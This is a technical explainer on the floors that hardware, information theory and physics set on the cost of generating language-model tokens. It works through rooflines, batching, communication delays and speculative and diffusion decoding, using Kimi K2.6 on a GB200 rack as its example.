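# Physical and information-theoretic limits on the cost of generating a token

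## What a token costs and what a floor is

A large language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, which average a little less than an English word, and it produces them one at a time. Each token takes time on a chip, traffic between the chip and its memory, and electricity. Together these make up most of the cost of inference, which means running a model after training.

Several kinds of limit keep that cost above zero. Today's chips can do only so much arithmetic and read only so much memory each second. Information theory bounds how much a model of a given size can store. More fundamentally, thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of heat for certain operations in any computer. The gap between current costs and these limits determines how much more work existing chips could do. If better software cut the cost of each token to a tenth, the same chips could run ten times as many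 copies of a model, with no new factory or power plant.

### How a model writes a token

A language model is a large set of learned numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The procedure is mostly matrix multiplications, arranged in layers that run one after another. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. The serving software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. In the simplest arrangement, a 500-token answer takes 500 passes through all the layers.

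Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time. For every token, each layer computes a key and a value, two short lists of numbers that the model uses to process later tokens. Prefill stores these in the KV cache, and each decode step reads the cache and adds one more entry. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire conversation for every new token.

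The computation runs on GPUs, chips that perform many multiplications and additions at once. Each of these is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The weights of a large model are far too large to fit beside a GPU's arithmetic units, so the GPU keeps them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory next to the processor, and reads them in as needed. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the GPU can read from HBM per second.

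A decode step has to read the model's weights from memory whether it advances one answer or several hundred. Servers therefore group requests into a batch and generate one token for each of them with a single read of the weights. The number of requests in the batch is the batch size.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Most of their layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The size of such a model can be given as the total number of parameters it stores or the number of active parameters it uses to compute one token.

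### A trillion-parameter model on one rack

Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their models' sizes, so these calculations need an open model. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate of how many tokens the world's chips could produce by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In May 2026 Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. The estimate assumes the model runs on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs linked fast enough to work on one model together. The same model and rack are the worked example throughout.

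| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | Moonshot AI |
| Active parameters per token | 32 billion | Moonshot AI |
| Experts | 384, of which each token uses 8 | Moonshot AI |
| Size of the weights at 4 bits each | 500 GB | Epoch AI |
| Memory in the rack (HBM) | 13.4 TB | NVIDIA |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | NVIDIA |
| Arithmetic at 4 bits | 720 PFLOP/s | NVIDIA |
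| Least acceptable speed for each user | 35 tokens per second | Epoch AI |

NVIDIA gives two figures for 4-bit arithmetic, 1,440 and 720 PFLOP/s, where one PFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second. The higher figure applies only when the chip can skip many zeros, so the lower one is right for an ordinary model. The 4-bit weights are realistic too, since Moonshot AI releases the model in that form and NVIDIA distributes a version in its own 4-bit format, *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026). The weights fill less than 4% of the rack's memory. Most of the rest is free for users' KV caches, each of which takes roughly 280 megabytes for an input of 8,000 tokens.

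### Price, average cost and marginal cost

"The cost of a token" can mean several quantities. One is the price a customer pays. Moonshot AI charges $4.00 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot AI sells close to cost while OpenAI keeps a gross margin of about 50% on its GPT models. If so, about half the price of GPT-5.5 is margin, and the price ratio overstates the difference in what the two models cost to run.

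Average cost is everything the provider spends on the service divided by the tokens it produces. It depends on throughput, utilization, power and hardware cost, according to *AI inference*, an explainer from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. A simpler version includes only chip time. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) multiplied the GPU-seconds each token takes by a rental rate of $2 an hour for NVIDIA's older H100 chip. Erdil found that 2024 market prices for two of Meta's Llama 3 models were less than twice the estimated cost of renting the GPUs.

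Marginal cost is the cost of one more token on a machine that is already running, and it can be far below the average. Epoch AI's figures for the Kimi K2.6 rack show why. Suppose a batch of B users each receive 1,000 output tokens after an input of 8,000. At full rated bandwidth, the memory traffic of the decode phase takes about

868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

The 868 milliseconds go on reading the 500 GB of weights a thousand times, and all the users share them. The other half a millisecond per user goes on reading that user's own KV cache. With 100 users the average comes to about 9.2 milliseconds of rack time per thousand tokens; with 800 it is 1.6. Adding one more user costs half a millisecond in either case. (With far fewer than 100 users the formula overstates the cost, because a small batch does not call on every expert and the rack can leave some of them unread. Past roughly 870 users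 the arithmetic, including that of prefill, becomes the slower part, and a bigger batch no longer makes tokens cheaper.)

A provider with a half-empty rack can thus cut its average cost several times over by finding more customers, without improving its software or chips.

### Why a falling price does not locate the floor

A floor is a cost per token that no provider can go below while certain things stay fixed. The speed at which prices fall is not a reliable guide to how much further they can fall, as an invented example shows.

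Suppose a model sells for $10 per million tokens, and the best possible software on the same chips could serve it for $2. A year later, a smaller model reaches the same test scores and sells for $1, and the best possible software could serve it for 10 cents. The price of that level of ability has fallen tenfold, but it has risen from five times the floor to ten times the floor, so the factor by which better software could lower it has doubled.

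Actual prices have fallen in much this way. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of benchmarks has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, o3 scored 75% at about $0.30 per question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna had roughly matched that score for $0.0004 per question. The price fell about 725-fold in under 18 months, but this doesn't show that anyone learned to run o3 more cheaply.

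Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the list price per token of any given model fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Adjusted for the models' rising capability, prices fell about 40% a year, and all of the difference came from new models replacing old ones. That is far slower than Roodman's 13-fold fall, partly because Roodman followed the cheapest way to reach a given score while Zhu followed all models on sale. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but the data for that covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Roodman's estimate and could not test that estimate.

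The two accounts disagree widely about how fast prices fall, but in both, prices fall mainly because new models replace old ones, and each new model has its own floor. List prices also leave out discounts and changes in margin. Finding out how much further costs can fall therefore requires calculating the floor directly.

### Four kinds of floor

What a floor means depends on what it holds fixed.

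The model-and-chip floor fixes both the model and the chip and lets only the software vary. In the standard way of multiplying matrices, each active weight contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active weights, so a token takes at least 64 billion operations, and a rack that performs 720 PFLOP/s needs at least 0.09 microseconds for them. Cleverer scheduling cannot get under that while the rack runs the same weights at the same precision. (It is a bare minimum, because it leaves out attention and the whole of prefill.)

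The architecture floor applies to a fixed network design, including its number of active parameters, running on any chip. The 64 billion operations are a floor of this kind. A faster chip performs them in less time and a more efficient chip uses less energy, but neither changes the number of operations.

The capability floor fixes only what the model must be able to do, such as scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. The model's size, design, training and hardware can all vary. Nobody knows where this floor lies for any broad ability, but it can be no higher than the cost of the cheapest model that does the job. GPT-5.6 Luna matched o3 at a much lower cost, so o3's cost was far above the minimum. Lower bounds are harder to find, though information theory supplies some for narrow abilities. For example, a model that has to recite a million random 16-bit numbers from memory must store at least 16 million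 bits, whatever its design.

The physical floor takes only the laws of nature as fixed. The best-known example is the Landauer limit: erasing one bit of information releases at least about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature.

A provider can get below one of these floors without changing the others. Suppose it replaces the GB200 rack with the newer GB300, which Epoch AI lists at 1,080 PFLOP/s for 4-bit arithmetic. The least time per token drops from 0.09 to 0.06 microseconds, so the old model-and-chip floor no longer applies, but the token still takes 64 billion operations. If the provider then switches to a model with 16 billion active parameters that does the same job equally well, the architecture floor halves, but the Landauer limit is still 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. When engineers are reported to have beaten a supposed limit on AI, they have usually changed something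 that was held fixed in calculating the limit.

For the same cost measured in the same unit, a floor that holds less fixed can only be lower or equal. On existing AI chips, software can close the gap between current performance and the model-and-chip floor. It can also replace the model with a more efficient one, which allows the cost to move toward the minimum for the required capability on those chips. Software cannot give a chip more memory bandwidth or faster arithmetic, so reaching any floor that depends on those improvements requires new hardware.

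### From tokens to workers

Cheaper tokens matter mostly for the amount of work they buy. One identity turns the first into the second:

workers = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker

A worker here is one continuously running session of a model, which runs for about as many hours a week as four full-time employees work. Li and Bye (2026) defined an agent the same way in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They multiplied the number of GPUs by the number of agents each could run at once, and estimated that the hardware they expected from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient model.

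The terms of the identity are not independent, and treating them as if they were can give badly wrong answers. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking consortium, published for NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at once, the machine produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 31.9 per request. With only five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 160.9 per request. Someone who combined the total from the first test with the per-request speed from the second would expect the machine to support about 304 workers at that speed, but the test at that speed had only five. Tokens per second per chip therefore has to be measured at the speed the workers need. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis does this in its agent test, which fixes a speed per agent (20, 60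 or 180 tokens per second for DeepSeek V4 Pro) and counts how many agents a system can sustain.

A chip's arithmetic rate is also an unreliable measure of its token output. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared the two across the chips that companies had sold and found that capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The identity counts streams of tokens rather than finished jobs. A model that solved the same problems in half as many tokens would get twice as much done on the same chips, but the number of workers would not change. Using worker counts to compare amounts of work therefore assumes a constant number of tokens per task, and this assumption applies to every worker count below.

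## The roofline: how fast a given model can run on a given chip

A chip's arithmetic rate is a poor guide to its token output because every operation needs numbers, and the chip has to fetch them from memory before it can combine them. Fetching and combining can go on at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the pace. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, put this into a formula for the multicore processors of the time:

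attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic rate) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. On a graph of speed against intensity, the roofline slopes upward and then turns flat. The corner, called the ridge point, is at an intensity equal to the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. A program to the left of the ridge point is memory-bound, so the chip's arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. A program to the right is compute-bound, so faster memory would not speed it up.

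Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors that had the same memory bandwidth, and the newer one had slightly more than four times the arithmetic rate. The ridge moved from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte, so a program that performed one operation per byte could run no faster on the newer chip.

The GB200 rack in the worked example performs 720 PFLOP/s at 4 bits and reads 576 TB/s from memory, so its ridge point is 1,250 operations per byte.

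### Why decode waits for memory and prefill does not

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. When it serves a single user, the rack reads every weight in each decode step and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. A 4-bit weight occupies half a byte, so the intensity is 4 operations per byte. At that intensity, the rack can use only about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) also attributes idle arithmetic units to the fact that decode loads a weight matrix for a single token and uses it only once before the next step.

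Prefill reads the same weights but processes the whole prompt in one pass. With 8,000 input tokens, the rack does 8,000 times as much arithmetic per byte of weights, which puts a dense model far to the right of the ridge.

For Kimi K2.6 the margin is narrower, because the rack reads all 500 GB of weights while each token uses only 32 billion of the trillion parameters. One 8,000-token prompt takes 512 trillion operations on the weights, or about 1,000 per byte read, which is a little short of the ridge. Attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the earlier ones, adds enough arithmetic to put the prompt past the ridge, and two prompts processed together are well past it.

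### What a batch can share

Batching does for decode roughly what a long prompt does for prefill: it gives the rack more arithmetic to do for each read of the weights. Erdil worked out the batch at which the reading and the arithmetic take equal time for a dense model on one GPU:

critical batch = bytes per weight × peak arithmetic rate ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For an H100 this is about 300 at both 16 and 8 bits, because halving the size of the numbers doubles the chip's arithmetic rate. *How fast can an LLM go?*, an online worked estimate last revised in July 2026, gives 295 for a pair of H100s.

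A mixture of experts needs a larger batch because the server reads all the experts while each token uses only a few. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, multiplied the batch of 300 by the ratio of total to active parameters. He took that ratio to be eight for DeepSeek's model, which gives a batch of about 2,400 users. The parameter counts quoted in the same lecture, 37 billion active out of about 700 billion, give a ratio of 19 and a batch of about 5,700. For Kimi K2.6 the ratio is 31, so the batch would be about 9,300.

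That calculation leaves out the KV cache, which users cannot share. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* that the attention read therefore stays memory-bound at any batch size. Some designs shrink each cache entry, but users still cannot share the entries.

For each Kimi K2.6 user with about 8,500 tokens of context, the rack must read 278 MB of cache at every step. At 1,800 users, the caches account for as much traffic as the weights. Each additional user adds about 0.48 microseconds of reading per step and at most about 0.5 microseconds of arithmetic, so adding any number of users brings decode on its own close to the ridge but not clearly past it.

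### The trillion-parameter rack, step by step

Epoch AI built its estimate of the rack's throughput from these pieces, for requests with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Decode reads the weights a thousand times, at 0.87 milliseconds a time, and prefill reads them once. The arithmetic for a prompt takes about 1 millisecond per user, of which 0.71 goes on the weights and the rest on attention. For a batch of B users, the times in milliseconds are:

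| Phase | Arithmetic | Memory traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens in | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens out | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

If the rack runs the two phases one after the other, each phase underuses the hardware that limits the other. Memory is nearly idle during prefill, and most of the arithmetic units are idle during decode for any batch of moderate size. The two phases together take about 868 + 1.5 × B milliseconds.

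Overlapping prefill, usually called chunked prefill, removes much of the waste. The server cuts incoming prompts into pieces and processes them alongside the decode steps of users who are already receiving answers, so that the prompts use the spare arithmetic. Total arithmetic and total memory traffic then run side by side, and the time for a batch becomes

the greater of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

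The two are equal at B = 869. At that batch size, overlapping cuts the time from about 2.2 seconds to 1.3, a two-thirds increase in speed from scheduling alone. With 100 users, overlapping increases speed by only about a tenth, because there are too few prompts to keep the idle arithmetic units busy.

| Users in the batch | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Rack output (tokens/s) | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Slower side |
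|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.97 s | 206,000 | 1,030 | memory |
| 500 | 1.12 s | 447,000 | 890 | memory |
| 870 | 1.31 s | 667,000 | 770 | equal |
| 2,000 | 3.0 s | 667,000 | 330 | arithmetic |
| 19,000 | 28.5 s | 667,000 | 35 | arithmetic |

Past 870 users, a larger batch slows everyone down and produces nothing extra.

The published version of this estimate gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3 × B milliseconds in one place and 0.5 × B in another. It also labels the 0.3 as the time for one decode step, but the weight arithmetic for one step takes only 0.09 microseconds per user, so the figure must cover all thousand steps. Using 0.3 instead of 0.5 moves the crossover to about 1,090 users and the ceiling to about 770,000 tokens per second. The article reports ceilings of 610,000 and later 640,000. Both figures come from a more detailed calculation, which accounts for attention work being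 harder to merge across requests than the other work. These ceilings differ by up to about 25%, which is small for an estimate of this kind.

The ceiling of 667,000 tokens per second means 1.5 microseconds of rack time per output token, about 17 times the 0.09 microseconds that one token's weight arithmetic requires. Most of the difference comes from the prompt. Each output token in this workload comes with eight input tokens, and attention adds arithmetic for all nine. Longer prompts increase the difference, since attention arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 25,000 input tokens, Epoch AI finds that arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at only 130 users.

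The formula leaves out the extra cache reads that overlapping requires. When a server processes a prompt in chunks, it has to read the cache of all earlier chunks for each new one. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens in chunks of 1,024, *How fast can an LLM go?* counts seven transfers of the first chunk's cache. The alternative is to run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, each sized for its own job. According to Ho and colleagues, DeepSeek does this for its V3 model and uses roughly ten times as many GPUs for decode as for prefill.

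### The time chips spend waiting for each other

The roofline formula predicts that going from 19,000 users to 870 makes every answer about 22 times faster at the same cost per token. Yet Epoch AI's spot checks found Moonshot AI serving Kimi K2.6 at around 35 tokens per second, and the leading closed models running at between 30 and 60. Moonshot AI may use different chips, and real contexts are often longer than 8,000 tokens, but the gap between predicted and observed speeds is wide enough to suggest that the formula is missing something.

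Communication is one missing piece. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a limit study from NVIDIA's research group, add it as a third term. Their model, LIMINAL, is

time per step = the greater of (arithmetic time) and (memory time), plus exposed latency.

Exposed latency is time in which the chips can do nothing useful. When a model runs on many chips, each chip computes part of a result, and the chips must exchange and combine these parts before the next operation can start. Davies and colleagues count three such exchanges per layer. They assign each one a latency of 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips take part and 0.2 microseconds when fewer do.

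The study's baseline system has up to 128 chips, each with 4 TB/s of HBM3e, the memory in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. At full size it reads 512 TB/s, close to the GB200 rack. Serving one user with Llama-405B, a dense 126-layer model from Meta stored at 8 bits, requires reading 405 GB of weights per token, which takes 0.79 milliseconds. The 378 synchronization exchanges take another 0.57 milliseconds. Together these times allow about 740 tokens per second. The study's results are 776 with 4,000 tokens of context and 743 with 128,000, which matches the plateau of about 750 it reports for HBM3e. Without any synchronization delay, the system would reach roughly 1,260 tokens per second.

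The arithmetic in that step takes about 3 microseconds, so it has little effect on how long the step takes. With one user, the study gives Llama-405B an intensity of 2 operations per byte, on chips whose ridge is near 560 operations per byte. With 32 users, the intensity rises to 61 at 4,000 tokens of context but falls to 41 at 128,000 tokens because the caches grow.

Adding chips increases speed, with diminishing returns. Llama-405B runs at 86 tokens per second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128, so sixteen times as many chips give nine times the speed. The gain from faster memory is limited for the same reason. The study estimates that quadrupling the bandwidth gives about a threefold gain, but its equation gives that for Llama-405B only if the exchanges take 0.2 microseconds. At 1.5 microseconds, the gain is less than twofold.

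LIMINAL's plateau may be too high because its assumptions about software are optimistic. In one check on an H100, a single matrix operation took five times as long as predicted. For mixtures of experts, its estimate is pessimistic in another respect, because it counts the time to read every expert even for a lone user. A server that read only the chosen experts could exceed the 661 tokens per second that LIMINAL gives for DeepSeek-V3, although the few chips holding those experts would then do all the reading. A dense model such as Llama-405B would not gain from this because all its weights must be read for each token.

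A fixed delay per step also pushes providers toward larger batches and slower answers than the roofline alone suggests. All the users in a batch wait through the same exchanges, so a larger batch spreads the delay over more users.

Memory capacity pushes the same way. In the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Pope gives the rule of thumb that a decode step should last about as long as the chips take to read all of their memory once. That time has been around 20 milliseconds for several generations of HBM. In a longer step, the chips could only read the same weights and caches again. The GB200 rack takes 23 milliseconds (13.4 TB divided by 576 TB/s), which gives each user about 43 tokens per second. That is in the range of the speeds Epoch AI observed, and about what one would expect from providers that fill their memory with the caches of long conversations.

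### Paying for speed

Erdil lets the provider choose the number of GPUs as well as the batch size, and asks what each speed costs. Splitting a model over N GPUs divides the weight read by N, but the exchanges take longer as more GPUs join them, roughly in proportion to the square root of N. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on H100s, Erdil's simplest version gives a time per token of about

0.64 × (√N − 1) + 42 ÷ N milliseconds.

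Generating each token takes 11 milliseconds on 4 GPUs, just over 4 milliseconds on 26, and more than 6 milliseconds on 100. The fastest service a customer can get from this hardware in this way is therefore about 234 tokens per second, on 26 GPUs.

By the same reasoning, the best attainable speed of a dense model is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well, at 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

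In this simple version, running at top speed costs only about three times as much as the arithmetic alone. Erdil considers that unrealistic because the results that GPUs send each other grow with the batch, and network bandwidth is limited. Fast service therefore requires smaller batches, which spread each weight read over fewer users. In the fuller model, running Llama 3 70B at 69 tokens per second costs $0.52 per million tokens, compared with about $0.11 if the arithmetic units were always busy. Most of this nearly fivefold difference comes from the faster service. Erdil chose 69 tokens per second because it is the best compromise between speed and cost for customers who value faster tokens as highly as 2024 prices implied.

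Some AI companies now sell this trade directly as a "fast mode", which delivers tokens 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. In the lecture, Pope attributes it mainly to smaller batches. A "slow mode" would save much less, because once the batch is large enough, the remaining cost is each user's own arithmetic and cache reads, which waiting longer does not reduce.

For Llama-405B, Erdil's fuller model allows at most 122 tokens per second, even with a small model guessing tokens in advance, while LIMINAL, by Davies and colleagues, allows about 750. Part of the gap comes from the slower memory on Erdil's H100s, and most of the rest comes from the assumed communication delay. Erdil assumes at least 10.8 microseconds per exchange, including the time to launch the operation on the GPU, and four exchanges per layer. This adds up to more than 5 milliseconds per pass, compared with 0.57 milliseconds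 in LIMINAL.

Erdil's figures come largely from NVIDIA's own communication software, and Erdil acknowledges that providers may have written something faster. The 1.5 microseconds comes from chips built for quick communication. How much better software could narrow the gap on existing GPUs depends on how much of the 10.8 microseconds is overhead in the code, which neither work establishes. The gap matters most for fast service to a few users. It matters less for a provider that wants cheap tokens, because a large batch spreads the delay over many tokens.

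### What the ceiling applies to

The estimate for the rack assumes that each pass through the weights yields one token per user, that every step reads the whole KV cache, and that a weight takes 4 bits. These assumptions are less fixed than the chip's arithmetic rate and bandwidth. With fewer than 870 users, memory limits throughput, so a server could produce more tokens per second by getting several tokens from each pass or storing the weights in fewer bits. Neither change would raise the ceiling of 667,000 tokens per second, because arithmetic sets it. Attending to only part of the context could raise it, because that saves attention arithmetic as well as cache reads.

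The ceiling depends on the model's design, which sets the operations and bytes needed per token. On the same 128 chips, with 4,000 tokens of context and as many users as fit, Davies and colleagues calculate at most 337,000 tokens per second for Llama-405B and 1.5 million for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 is larger, with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The formula doesn't measure the quality of the tokens, so a ceiling for one model on one chip doesn't limit how few operations and bytes another model could need to do the same work.

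## Producing several tokens per pass through the weights

The roofline limits how often a rack can read a model's weights. It limits token generation only because ordinary decoding produces one token per user for each read. If each pass produced three tokens per user, reading the weights for a thousand-token answer from Kimi K2.6 would take about 290 milliseconds instead of 868 on the same chips. Reads of the KV cache would fall by the same factor.

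A model cannot compute probabilities for the fifth token before it has the fourth. But if a server has a guess at the next few tokens, it could check them all in one pass, the way it processes a prompt during prefill.

### Drafting and checking

This is speculative decoding, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. A small, fast draft model does the guessing for the large target model. One round has four steps:

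1. The draft model writes k tokens one at a time, and the server records the probability q(x) that it gave each token x.
2. The target model processes all k tokens in a single pass, which yields its own probability p(x) for each of them and a distribution for the token that would follow.
3. Working from left to right, the server accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, the server throws away the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts all k tokens, it draws one more from the target model's distribution.

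A round therefore produces at least one token and at most k + 1.

The output has exactly the distribution the target model would have produced alone. Suppose only two tokens are possible, A and B. The target model gives A 70% and B 30%, and the draft model gives each 50%. Half the time the draft is A, and the server always accepts it. The other half it is B, which the server accepts with probability 0.3/0.5, so B comes out 30% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, the server rejects B and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave too little probability. Here that is only A, so A comes out 70% of the time.

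The general proof has the same shape. A token x comes out through acceptance with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). It comes out as a replacement with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). The two add up to p(x), however bad the draft model is. A bad draft model only makes the process slower. (On real machines the outputs do differ slightly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, attribute this to floating-point variation, and found similar differences between batch sizes with no speculation at all.)

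### How many tokens a pass yields

The chance of accepting a drafted token is the sum of min(p, q) over the vocabulary, where p and q are the probabilities the two models assign to each token. This equals one minus the total variation distance between the models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. In the example, the distance is 0.2, so the acceptance rate is 80%.

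If every drafted token has the same acceptance rate a, the j-th one survives with probability a^j, because the server must also have accepted all those before it. Adding the one token that every round guarantees gives

expected tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a).

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, each pass yields about 3.4 tokens on average. Doubling the draft to eight tokens raises the average only to 4.3, and no draft length can raise it above 5.

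Drafting also takes time. If one step of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time of a target pass, the speedup is the expected number of tokens per target pass divided by 1 + kc. A more accurate draft model can therefore give a smaller speedup if it is slower. Leviathan and colleagues tested this on T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, translating English into German for one user at a time. A 77-million-parameter draft model had an acceptance rate of 0.75 and made translation 3.4 times as fast. An 800-million-parameter draft model had an acceptance rate of 0.82 but made translation only 1.7 times as fast.

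The constant acceptance rate is a simplification. For GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues measured rates of 0.92, 0.68 and 0.38 at successive drafted positions. A constant rate of 0.92 would give 3.5 tokens per pass, but the measured rates give about 3 at most.

### Prediction heads

A separate draft model has to process the whole prompt and keep its own KV cache. Multi-token prediction heads avoid most of this because they are a few extra layers attached to the target model and draft from its internal state.

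*Efficient and Robust Drafting with Multi-Token Prediction* (Galgani, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the version Google built for its Gemma 4 models. The drafter's four layers take the target's final activations as input and read the target's KV cache directly, so it needs no prefill and no cache of its own. The drafter for the dense 31-billion-parameter model has 500 million parameters. With eight drafted tokens and one user, it yielded 4.26 tokens per pass and made generation 3.14 times as fast. On the same hardware, the best settings of two rival drafters, DFlash and EAGLE-3, gave speedups of 2.60 and 2.10 times.

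On the 26-billion-parameter mixture of experts, the same design yielded 3.27 tokens per pass but a speedup of only 1.34. Different drafted tokens use different experts, so the server reads more weights to check a draft than to produce one token. The speedup rose to between 1.55 and 1.71 once the batch reached three requests, because the requests shared some of those reads. A Kimi K2.6 rack serving several hundred users reads nearly every expert at every step anyway, so this penalty should mostly disappear there.

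Accepted drafts can be much longer. *DARTree* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) checks a tree of alternative continuations instead of a single chain. Its best configuration accepted 12.97 tokens per round, and the paper reports speedups of up to 9.73× with no change to the output distribution.

### Writing a block at a time

Text diffusion models drop the left-to-right order within a block. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes one that Google DeepMind built by retraining the Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model. The model starts from 256 random tokens and predicts the whole block in one pass. The sampler keeps the predictions with the least uncertainty, replaces the others with fresh random tokens and runs the model again. After about 12 passes the block is stable, and the model moves on to the next block.

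DiffusionGemma produces about 20 tokens per pass. On one H100 serving one user, it wrote 1,479 tokens per second, compared with 303 for the original model with prediction heads and 204 without. The gain is smaller than 20-fold mainly because each pass takes 3.2 times as long. A block of 256 tokens uses about 84 of the 128 experts in each layer, compared with 8 for a single token.

Quality fell by different amounts on different tests. On grade-school mathematics the scores were almost equal, at 96.3 and 96.7. On AIME 2026, a competition mathematics exam, the diffusion model scored 69.1 to the original's 88.3, and on GPQA Diamond it scored 73.2 to 82.3. Most of that loss came from generating by diffusion, because the retrained weights scored 84.2 and 79.8 when they generated one token at a time. The diffusion model's answers were also shorter, averaging about 4,000 tokens against 7,200, so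 its advantage in finishing time was larger than its advantage in tokens per second.

Other diffusion models appear to lose less quality. Mercury 2, a commercial model from Inception Labs, scored 91.7 on AIME in the same tests at about 600 tokens per second, though its size and hardware are unknown. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), NVIDIA reports that its Nemotron Diffusion models have two to eight times the throughput of comparable sequential models, with similar quality.

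There is a theoretical reason to expect errors on long chains of reasoning. Within one pass, the model picks the token at each position without seeing what it is picking at the others, so the choices can conflict. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proves that masked diffusion, a variant that starts from blanks instead of random tokens, can reach near-optimal perplexity, an average measure of prediction error per token, in a number of steps that does not grow with length. But to get whole sequences right, the number of steps must grow in proportion to length, which removes the advantage. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) gives a more favorable result of about 1/ε steps for an error of ε, but it measures error as a divergence between distributions and assumes a perfectly trained model. DiffusionGemma's scores fit the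 result about whole sequences better, since they drop a lot on long reasoning problems and negligibly on short ones, but one model is weak evidence.

### When the arithmetic runs out

Every drafted token requires arithmetic, whether or not the server keeps it. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, the target model computes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens on average, about 1.5 times the arithmetic per token of ordinary decoding. The extra arithmetic adds little time when the arithmetic units would otherwise be waiting for memory. *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) finds that the speedup is at most what the server would gain by using all of that idle capacity, which larger batches also use.

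The Kimi K2.6 rack shows how the two compete. With overlapping prefill, the time for a batch of B users was the greater of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. Speculation at the rates above, with a drafter of negligible cost, changes this to about

the greater of 1.74 × B and 259 + 0.15 × B milliseconds.

| Users in the batch | Ordinary decoding (tokens/s) | With speculation (tokens/s) | Ratio |
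|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 365,000 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 206,000 | 573,000 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 447,000 | 573,000 | 1.3 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 573,000 | 0.86 |

With speculation, the rack becomes compute-bound at about 160 users instead of 870, and its maximum total output is 14% lower. A provider with enough users to fill the rack would do better without speculation. Speculation lets the rack produce nearly the same total output with far fewer users, each of whom gets a much faster answer.

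Epoch AI estimates that speculation gives a gain of about 3× on decode at a fixed batch size but 1.6 to 2× overall, because it does not speed up prefill. The overall figure matches a server that runs prefill and decode one after the other. With 400 users, prefill takes about 400 milliseconds and decode about 1,070, so cutting decode to a third raises output 1.9-fold. When the two phases overlap, the gain depends on the batch and can range from the full 3× to a net loss.

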